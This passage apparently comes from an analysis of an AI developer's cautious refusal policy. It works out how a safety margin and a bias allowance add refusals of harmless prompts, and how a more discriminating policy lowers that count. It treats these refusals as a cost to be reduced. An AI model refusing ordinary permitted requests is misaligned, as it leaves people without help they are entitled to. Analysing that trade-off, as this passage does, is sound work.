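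The developer can also make the cautious policy more useful, so that each point of margin adds fewer refusals. If that policy refused 30% of harmless prompts at the same harm rate of 0.2%, the multiplier would fall from 14.3 to 10.7, and the margin of 0.59 points would add 6.3 refusals per 100 prompts instead of 8.4. Of these remedies, only this one also reduces the number of refusals added by an allowance for bias. An allowance of 0.34 points adds 4.9 refusals per 100 prompts with the original cautious policy and 3.6 with the improved one.
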